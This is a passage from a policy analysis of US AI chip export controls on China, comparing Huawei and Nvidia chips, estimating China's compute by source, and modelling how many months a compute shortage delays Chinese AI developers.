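BIS can change its own rules quickly, as it did with the H20, so some lawmakers want to write limits into law. American Action Forum describes four bills, none of which had become law by early December.

| Bill | Main purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make exported chips traceable, so that officials can detect smuggling | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
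| MATCH Act | Close gaps in the equipment controls and bring allies into line | Before Congress |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit authority over cloud access | Passed the House |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Write limits on the most advanced chips into law | Before Congress |

Supporters hope to attach several of these measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

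Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not stop much smuggling soon. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, notes that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. The department could choose electronic location checks or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman sensibly objects that smugglers can move chips back and forth if they know when inspectors are coming.

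### How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's

Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing performance of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 each. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, at half an H100.

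| Source | Chips compared | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sahu | Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Ascend 950 | About 3× |
| Cottier and Bye's conversion | B300 and Ascend 910C | About 3.3× |
| Somala and Bye | B300 and Ascend 950 | About 7× |

If the B300 equals 2.5 H100s in computing power and the Ascend 950 equals half an H100, Nvidia's advantage is fivefold rather than sevenfold. The two estimates probably differ because of number formats. Chips can do more calculations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, and the newest Nvidia chips gain the most from the shortest formats. Developers don't use those formats for every task, so five to seven times is a reasonable range for the two companies' current flagships.

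The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also gave a fivefold advantage, based on the companies' 2025 roadmaps, and forecast that it would reach seventeenfold by 2027. It noted that Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its current best, which agrees with Epoch AI's figures for the 950 and the 910C. The article argues for keeping the controls, and stressing Huawei's weakness helps that case. Huawei has since brought forward its next generation, so the 2027 forecast may prove too pessimistic about the company.

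Huawei presents its prospects more favourably. It announced its roadmap in September 2025 (Gordon, 2025, *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*) and plans to make up for weaker chips by connecting 8,192 of them in one system. Nvidia connects 72 in a rack at full speed. A bigger system helps, but it does not make 8,192 weak chips perform like 8,192 strong ones, because distant chips communicate more slowly.

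Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye estimate that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are also seven times as powerful, the total computing power of Huawei's output is roughly 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, partly because it cannot buy the equipment to make denser chips.

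Moving training to Huawei's chips is harder than moving inference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. DeepSeek built V4 to run on the Ascend 950 and other Chinese chips, but according to Kumar and Sahu, it may have trained the model on a mix of H800s and 910Cs.

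### China's compute by source

No official total exists for China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, estimates it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That figure includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Adding up separate estimates for each source gives a rough check on the total.

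Most domestic chips are Huawei's. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B, each of which has perhaps a third of the computing power of an H100. Together, these chips equal about 0.9 million H100s. Adding another six months of production, estimated as half of the forecast yearly output, brings the total to 1.3 to 1.5 million, depending on the mix of chips.

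Some of these chips are only partly Chinese because they use processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) made by TSMC. Huawei obtained a large stock of these dies through intermediaries, despite US restrictions. Huawei's sales figures already include them, so adding them separately would count them twice. Past sales therefore overstate how many chips SMIC can make, and Huawei's output could fall once the stock runs out.

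According to figures from the research firm IDC, relayed by AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia legally shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000, and Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together shipped nearly 400,000. An H20 is equivalent to about 0.15 H100s, so Nvidia's shipments would equal about 100,000 H100s if all were H20s and about 700,000 if all were H200s. The low end is more likely, since Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late April.

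Smuggling is the most uncertain source of computing power. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all B200s, at about 2 kilowatts each, they would have the computing power of 1.9 million H100s.

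The public evidence supports a smaller number. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap arises innocently because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is 220,000 chips, or 0.2 to 0.55 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are an even larger route, but it sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

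Criminal cases confirm that large smuggling schemes exist but don't establish their total size. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. At the same price per server, that would be about 50,000 chips.

For rented foreign capacity, the only available estimate is the Institute for Progress's figure of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

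| Source | Millions of H100-equivalents, autumn 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.3 to 1.5 | Each recent chip is worth 0.5 to 0.76 H100s |
| Other Chinese makers, first half of 2026 only | 0.1 to 0.2 | Each chip is worth 0.2 to 0.5 H100s |
| Legal Nvidia imports, first half of 2026 only | 0.1 to 0.7 | Between all H20s and all H200s |
| Smuggled chips | 0.2 to 1.9 | Between this year's trade data and SemiAnalysis's full estimate |
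| Rented abroad | 1.0 | Institute for Progress estimate |
| Total | 2.7 to 5.3 | No chip counted twice |

The Institute's 4.6 million is near the top of this range. The table leaves out legal imports from before 2026, which would raise the total, but it includes some Huawei chips that customers have not yet installed.

The Institute expected China's total to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of that, or 5.7 million, including 2.8 million in foreign data centres. The Institute made this forecast before the November rule, so the foreign figure now looks too high unless BIS grants many licences or Chinese companies find new ways to rent.

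### The scale of American compute

Nvidia's 6 million chips for 2026 amount to at least 15 million H100-equivalents, more than three times China's estimated total from all sources and years. Most of Nvidia's chips go to American companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about sixteen times as much compute for training as China.

American Action Forum reports that US companies accounted for 96% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This share is based on who designed the chips, so an Nvidia chip smuggled into Shanghai counts as American. The figure is a good measure of US leverage over the chip supply, but it overstates how much compute Americans control.

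Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it contains. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the Institute's estimate for all the foreign capacity that China rents.

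Buildings and electricity are less of a constraint for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. These totals include non-AI data centres, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Still, the United States has roughly twice China's data-centre capacity but sixteen times its training compute, which suggests that China is mainly short of good chips.

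The relaxed controls on the H200 allow each of ten approved Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 altogether. Kumar and Sahu call this relaxation marginal. It is small beside American spending, but the chips would increase China's present total by about a sixth if Beijing let the companies buy them all.

### The largest run, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for research experiments, for running models for users, and for the largest training run, which produces their best model. When chips are scarce, a developer can maintain the largest run by cutting back on the other uses. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3, for example, probably used only a small share of the company's compute for the year.

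One training run requires only a small share of a country's compute. If the chips at Horinger worked at 40% of their peak speed, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. At half that efficiency, which may be more realistic for Huawei's software, the run would take about ten weeks. The harder problem is getting tens of thousands of chips in one place and keeping them working together. Chinese companies may be learning to do this with domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips.

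Inference can use far more compute than training because it continues for as long as people use the model. A model with R1's 37 billion active parameters needs about 74 billion operations per token. If a million programmers each ran an agent that processed 10 million tokens a day, they would together use 7.4 × 10^23 operations daily. At that rate, they would match the training run's roughly 10^26 operations in four and a half months. Ten million programmers would match it in two weeks.

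Users are therefore likely to notice a shortage first, through higher prices, slower answers or limits on use. Kumar and Sahu find that a shortage of domestic chips and slow connections between them are limiting wider use of DeepSeek's models in China. Developers can partly avoid the problem by publishing their models' weights, since companies abroad can then run the models on their own chips. Weaker chips are also more useful for inference than for a huge training run, because many inference jobs can run on separate small groups of chips.

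A shortage of compute for experiments is harder to see. Researchers test fewer ideas, or test them at a smaller scale, and progress slows later. Reinforcement learning worsens the shortage because a model has to generate millions of attempts during training, so researchers and users compete for the same chips.

One strong model shows that its developer had enough chips for one successful training run, but it is poor evidence of how many experiments the developer can run next year or how many customers it can serve. A large user base can also be a misleading measure of computing power. ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If each used 5,000 tokens a day in short chats, together they would need about a sixth as many tokens as the million programmers with agents.

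## Does rapid catch-up show that chip controls have failed?

Chinese developers have built some of the world's best AI models during four years of US chip controls, and many observers conclude that the controls do not work. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts put the United States three or more years ahead when the controls began in October 2022. The lead then shrank to months, and in July 2026, just after the release of Kimi K3, it seemed to be down to weeks. The argument can be set out in three steps:

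1. The controls aim to keep China from reaching frontier capability.
2. Chinese developers reach frontier capability within months of American ones.
3. Therefore the controls have failed.

Rapid catch-up would show that chip controls have failed if their aim is to keep China from the frontier altogether. If the aim is a longer American lead, the controls have failed only if the lead would have been just as long without them.

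### What officials wanted the controls to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the 2022 rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), concerns China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The Bureau's rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of success against those aims, because a country could have an excellent chatbot and still lack the computers it wanted for designing weapons.

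Officials were thinking about commercial AI too. Christopher Miller, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), writes that the US government had been following research on how models improve with more compute, and that the 2022 rules explicitly targeted China's AI industry. Three weeks before the rules appeared, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022, in a passage reprinted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) described the October rules more starkly, as an attempt to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

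At a hearing on 3 December 2026, senators were still describing the aim of chip controls in different ways (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, spoke of a race that would have a winner and wanted the door "slammed shut" on advanced chips for China. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, worried that the Chinese military would use American AI technology against the United States. The table compares the main aims with the situation in late 2026.

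| Aim | What would show failure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips out of military use | Chinese forces use restricted chips, or manage as well without them | US allegations, with few public details |
| Keep the largest possible lead in chips | Chinese chips close in on American ones | Nvidia's flagship is five to seven times as powerful as Huawei's |
| Keep American models ahead | Chinese models draw level or overtake | Most general estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind |
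| Stop advanced chips from reaching Chinese users | Large-scale smuggling or rental | Probably more than a million H100-equivalents, smuggled or rented abroad |

The controls have plainly not kept advanced chips from Chinese users, and this is evident without benchmark results. They have done much better at preserving a lead in chips. Rapid catch-up is most directly evidence about the lead in models, which is a matter of degree. A lead of several months counts against the controls only if they did little to produce it or if it is too short to be useful.

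### DeepSeek's legal chips

DeepSeek, whose R1 model is usually cited as evidence that the controls failed, had bought many of its chips legally. It reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on Nvidia's H800, which was on sale in China because of a mistake in the 2022 rules. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains how the mistake happened. The rules limited processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design something better within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips by blowing tiny electrical fuses, which it normally does to work around manufacturing defects. Nvidia used the fuses to slow the links on its A100 without changing the processing power and sold the result as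 the A800, and it needed only minor redesign to make the H800.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rules until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year after the first rules, though that includes some chips rarely used for AI. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that a faster correction would have left DeepSeek with the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. The final V3 training run was about 58 days' work for 2,000 H800s. If processing power were the limiting factor, the same run would have taken 2,000 H20s more than a year, and finishing it in 58 days would have required about 13,000 H20s. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls existed.

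This defence of the controls weakens over time. Nvidia had to stop selling H800s to China three years ago, yet Kimi K3 came within about five months of the frontier in July 2026. To explain the newer models, defenders have to point to H20s, smuggled servers and rented foreign chips. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks such leaks are unavoidable. He argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that controls on compute cannot work without taking in "ever-expanding parts of the digital economy". The November rule on remote access supports that view, since it extended the controls from chip shipments to the customers of foreign data centres. Even CSIS, which wants to keep the controls, expected large-scale smuggling to be exceedingly difficult to prevent and thought the controls could at best slow China down.

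### How many months a compute shortage buys

A simple model shows how long a shortage of compute might delay a follower. Suppose the leader trains a frontier model today with an amount of compute C, while the follower has only C/r. If r is 10, the follower has a tenth as much. The follower's compute grows by a factor g each year, so after t years it has (C/r) × g^t. Meanwhile, better algorithms and data divide the compute needed for today's frontier capability by a factor a each year, so after t years the follower needs C / a^t. It catches up when it has as much as it needs:

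(C/r) × g^t = C / a^t

C cancels, which leaves (g × a)^t = r. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln r / ln(g × a).

With r = 10 and g = a = 3, the delay t is 2.30 / 2.20, or about 1.05 years (12.6 months). Doubling the shortage to r = 20 adds 3.8 months. If r is 10 but distillation cuts the compute the follower needs to a third, the shortage is effectively 3.3-fold and the delay falls to 6.6 months.

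These figures are illustrative and change a good deal with the inputs. In the next table, the row with g = 4.6 uses growth rates that CSIS took from Epoch AI in 2025. The last row assumes faster rates from more recent estimates, with compute growing fivefold and software improving tenfold each year. All the rows start from a tenfold shortage.

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute (g) | Yearly fall in the compute needed (a) | Delay in months | Months added by doubling the shortage | Delay if distillation cuts the need threefold |
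|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 3 | 25.2 | 7.6 | 13.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 18.4 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 4.6 | 3 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so each extra month of delay requires a larger increase in the shortage than the last. With g = a = 3, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold shortage only doubles the delay, from about one year to two. A threefold saving from distillation shortens the delay by six months, which is more than the delay added by doubling the shortage. The gap could shrink even if a government tightened chip controls considerably, provided followers found a better way to learn from the leaders' models. Blocking distillation might delay followers as much as a large cut in China's chip supply.

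Controls can also slow the growth of China's compute, and that effect builds up. If American compute grows fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, the shortage gets two-thirds larger each year and, with a = 3, the delay lengthens by about 2.8 months.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, offers some realistic values for r. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, combined with ending H200 sales, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. With g = a = 3, that would lengthen the delay from 9.8 months to 13.6. National totals are only a rough guide, since a company can put an unusually large share of its chips into one model. The formula also leaves out the time a follower needs to work out a new method and start a training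 run.

Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months for Chinese models. This is almost exactly the gap predicted in the last row for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no help from distillation. With g = a = 3, the same gap would imply an effective shortage of only 3.6-fold. We can't tell from the measurements which description is right. But catching up within months is compatible with a severe chip shortage, so it does not show that chips have stopped mattering.

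### Signs that the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers complain about the shortage. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money "has never been the problem" but that bans on advanced chips were, according to AI Frontiers. More recently, Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, according to Epoch AI. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the November rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes the sudden change in Chinese firms' prospects to chip restrictions combined with measures against distillation.

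Executives can use a shortage to excuse delays or ask for state support, so their statements need some discounting. Smuggling is stronger evidence of a shortage. CSIS cites reporting that large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China had almost no customers while the A800 and H800 were legal. The trade grew after those chips were no longer legally available, and few buyers would risk buying smuggled chips if they could easily replace them with legal ones.

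A chip shortage should affect inference as well as training. After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it could not meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. But AI Frontiers cites media reports from around the same time that as many as 80% of China's AI chips might be unused. Many medium-sized data centres were too unreliable to serve models at scale, and state-owned companies had managed some of them badly. Miller suggests that the controls may have made this worse by persuading state-owned companies that buying AI chips was politically important, though he considers the evidence for this weak.

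The performance gap has not closed either. On private tests, open-weight models were still eight to ten months behind in 2026. Defenders can therefore say the controls have helped keep China a follower. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes the more modest claim that, even with smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development.

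Critics accept much of this evidence but think it matters little. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but argues that developers are adapting, for example through better memory management and synthetic data. Miller, who thinks the controls have succeeded in other ways, also concluded in 2025 that they had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

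Miller's evidence of success comes mainly from chipmaking. SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. Miller argues that SMIC would then have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Chinese memory makers would have benefited too. This claim about what the controls prevented is better supported than any comparable claim about AI models, because the blocked sale is a known event and the machines have no close substitute. But it concerns controls on equipment, which could work even if controls on finished chips did not.

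### The case that the controls backfire

Some critics go further and say the controls help China. Brookings argued in January 2025 that engineers who cannot get more compute learn to use what they have efficiently, so once China produces its own advanced chips, it will also have better algorithms. The Diplomat (2025) suggested that without the controls, Chinese companies might have copied the huge capital spending of their American rivals.

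Chip scarcity seems to have influenced what DeepSeek worked on. As the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out, many of its techniques suit chips with slow links between them, the main weakness of the H800. But American companies can use the published techniques too, and the largest advances have come from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI notes that the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

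The lag formula gives the efficiency gain that scarcity would have to produce to offset the lost compute. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute under the controls and would have had a quarter without them. The controls would then have had to make these developers 2.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, through methods that American companies could not copy. No published evidence shows an effect of that size.

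A more convincing version of the argument concerns China's chip industry. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reported in 2022 that, according to critics, Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and without customers they lacked the scale to improve. The critics argued that the United States gave these designers customers by banning Nvidia's best chips.

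Much of this has come true. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, Nvidia accounted for about 41% of the chips shipped by the main suppliers. The US commerce secretary had put Huawei's AI chip output at 200,000 for 2025, and Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million for 2026. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Software is also adapting. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek V4 running on their products on the day of its release, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

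Defenders reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Mueller mentions a $47 billion state semiconductor fund from 2024 and Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia. Both suggest that lifting the controls would not win back the old market. Critics can answer that the controls taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can supply. If the equipment controls hold, the chip controls may do less to strengthen Huawei than critics fear. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 show how much depends on the equipment controls. The table gives its ratios of American to Chinese compute, with the corresponding delay for g = a = 3 in brackets. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through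 US cloud providers.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rented access | 5 times (8.8 months) | 3 times (6.0 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times (15.5 months) | 5 times (8.8 months) |

Critics of the controls would expect strict enforcement to speed up Chinese chipmaking and looser rules to keep China dependent. If they are completely right, the United States ends up with a fivefold advantage under either policy. If Chinese production doesn't depend on US policy, strict enforcement leads to a larger advantage in both columns. Strict enforcement would therefore leave the United States with a smaller advantage than looser rules only if it made Chinese chipmaking grow even more than Rhodium's optimistic case assumes. This comparison doesn't include lost American revenue and influence.

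Huang is the best-known advocate of continued sales. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the December hearing, gives as its first principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Its second is that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, so Huang already concedes that China should not have equal access. *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars from sales to China. That is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully, but it does not make them false, and Anthropic, on the other side of the debate, also has a commercial interest.

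American chips don't guarantee American influence, however. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. For example, a customer in Jakarta can run Kimi on Nvidia hardware. The controls also hadn't given Huawei control of foreign markets by mid-2025. Miller found only one announced deal to deploy Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. Almost all AI data centres outside China used Western chips. Nvidia has lost sales in China, but there is much less evidence of a wider loss of American influence.

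### What the gap would have been without controls

Nobody can observe how much compute Chinese companies would have had if they could have bought chips freely after 2022. They might still have had less than the American leaders, which raise and spend far more money. The effect of the controls therefore depends on how large the shortage would have been without them. Suppose the shortage is tenfold now and g = a = 3. If it would have been eightfold without the controls, they have added only 1.2 months to the gap. If it would have been fourfold, they have added 5 months, and if it would have been twofold, 8.8 months.

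Liang's remark about money suggests that DeepSeek, at least, would have bought many more chips without the controls. The Diplomat also suggests, though in an argument against the controls, that Chinese companies would have copied American capital spending. An effect of a few months seems more likely than none, but the evidence is too weak for a precise estimate.

The trend in the gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence of whether chip controls have failed. A steady gap of about seven months could mean that the controls are irrelevant and all developers improve at the same pace, or that Chinese developers would have caught up completely with more chips. One analysis finds that the gap has grown since R1, which appeared 14 months after the H800 ban took effect, about when a shortage of new chips should begin to affect models. But American companies greatly increased their spending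 over the same period, which would have widened the gap even without controls.

Other observations could separate the two explanations better, and the following table lists the most useful ones.

| Observation | Expected if controls have little effect | Expected if controls lengthen the gap | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for restricted chips | Chinese companies make do with legal ones | They smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Extensive smuggling and rental |
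| Delays after the November 2026 rule | Similar for all Chinese developers | Longer for those that rent abroad | Moonshot expects long delays |
| Followers elsewhere with similar budgets but free access to chips | No closer to the frontier than Chinese ones | Closer to the frontier | No careful comparison |
| Chinese developers with different amounts of compute | Similar progress | Faster progress with more compute | Little public data |

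The demand for restricted chips shows that the controls constrain developers, but it does not show how many months of delay they cause. Comparing followers in different countries would help estimate that delay, although a French company such as Mistral also differs from Moonshot in its staff, customers and willingness to train on American models' outputs.

The November rule offers the best test because it should affect some Chinese developers far more than others. Meituan already trains on Chinese chips, so it has less to lose from the rule than Moonshot. A Moonshot model that arrived on time would mean that neither the rule nor the new safeguards against distillation had slowed the company much. A late model would be harder to interpret, because either measure could have caused the delay.

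Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and announced K3 in July 2026, so its next should come around January 2027. It may be able to finish that model on rented chips before the licensing deadline of 17 February. The one after it, due around July, will be a better test. If Moonshot has actually lost its foreign compute by then and still releases a model on schedule, as close to the frontier as K3 was, that will be much stronger evidence than R1 was that chip controls barely slow Chinese developers.

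## What a lead of several months is worth

Even if chip controls add a few months to the American lead, that time is useful only if the leader can do something with it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. The answers depend on what leadership means.

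### Four meanings of leadership

A country can lead in AI by having the best model, running models at the largest scale, using them widely in its companies and government, or supplying them to other countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, divides the competition in a similar way but adds political resilience while AI disrupts the economy. It treats compute as an input to every part of the competition. Anthropic considers having the best model most important, because capability also drives sales, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting and exporting them faster.

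| Meaning of leadership | Typical measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Months between equal scores | US ahead by four to eight months on most general estimates |
| Running models at scale | AI chips in use | US far ahead |
| Adoption at home | Share of firms and agencies that use AI in their work | Little comparable data |
| Supplying other countries | Usage, downloads, revenue | China strong in open-weight models, US in revenue |

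A fast follower can trail in the first row for years and still compete in the others, because many jobs don't need the newest model. If a job requires a capability the frontier reached a year ago, a developer six months behind has had it for six months. Buyers will then choose by price, speed and control over their data. Foreign hosts also make up for some of China's shortage of chips for running models. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

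Beijing seems to care less about the first row than Washington does. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise describes the two countries as running "very different races".

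*Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's historical argument for putting adoption first. Electricity transformed American productivity only decades after the invention of the dynamo, once factories had reorganised and workers had retrained. If AI follows the same pattern, a country that needs 15 years to reorganise its industry will gain far more than one that starts six months earlier but needs 20.

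The argument is weaker for uses that need little reorganisation. Anthropic expects a government to put a new ability to military use within weeks if it can find software vulnerabilities or direct drone swarms. A six-month lead could matter a great deal for such uses, even if it made no difference to a car factory's productivity.

### Chinese models inside American companies

Some American companies use Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. It found that companies from start-ups to members of the Fortune 500 had adopted the models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The models were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and the committees concluded that no American open-weight model matched them on price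 and performance.

The investigators obtained documents and briefings from three companies. The table gives the main details, as reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

| Company | Chinese models | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of some 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
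| DoorDash, a food-delivery company | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool | A base model from Moonshot | The basis of Composer 2, its flagship coding model |

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees say that much of it is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures miss them. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the Moonshot connection became public only after an independent developer identified it. Even heavy use of Chinese models can be a small part of a company's total AI use. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited", according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*.

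The chairmen fear a repeat of the Huawei affair, in which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

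A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later ones, so users depend on the developer mostly for future versions. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access to new versions would have time to change supplier while its existing model aged, so withholding them gives much less leverage than being able to switch off a service.

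### Prices and worldwide use

Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $25, or 89 times as much. That exaggerates the saving because Flash is a light version of V4 and Opus is a flagship model. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, says Chinese open-weight models are typically 60% to 90% cheaper than the American flagships. A model that costs a tenth as much and fails half the time still costs a fifth as much per success, though staff also have to find the failures.

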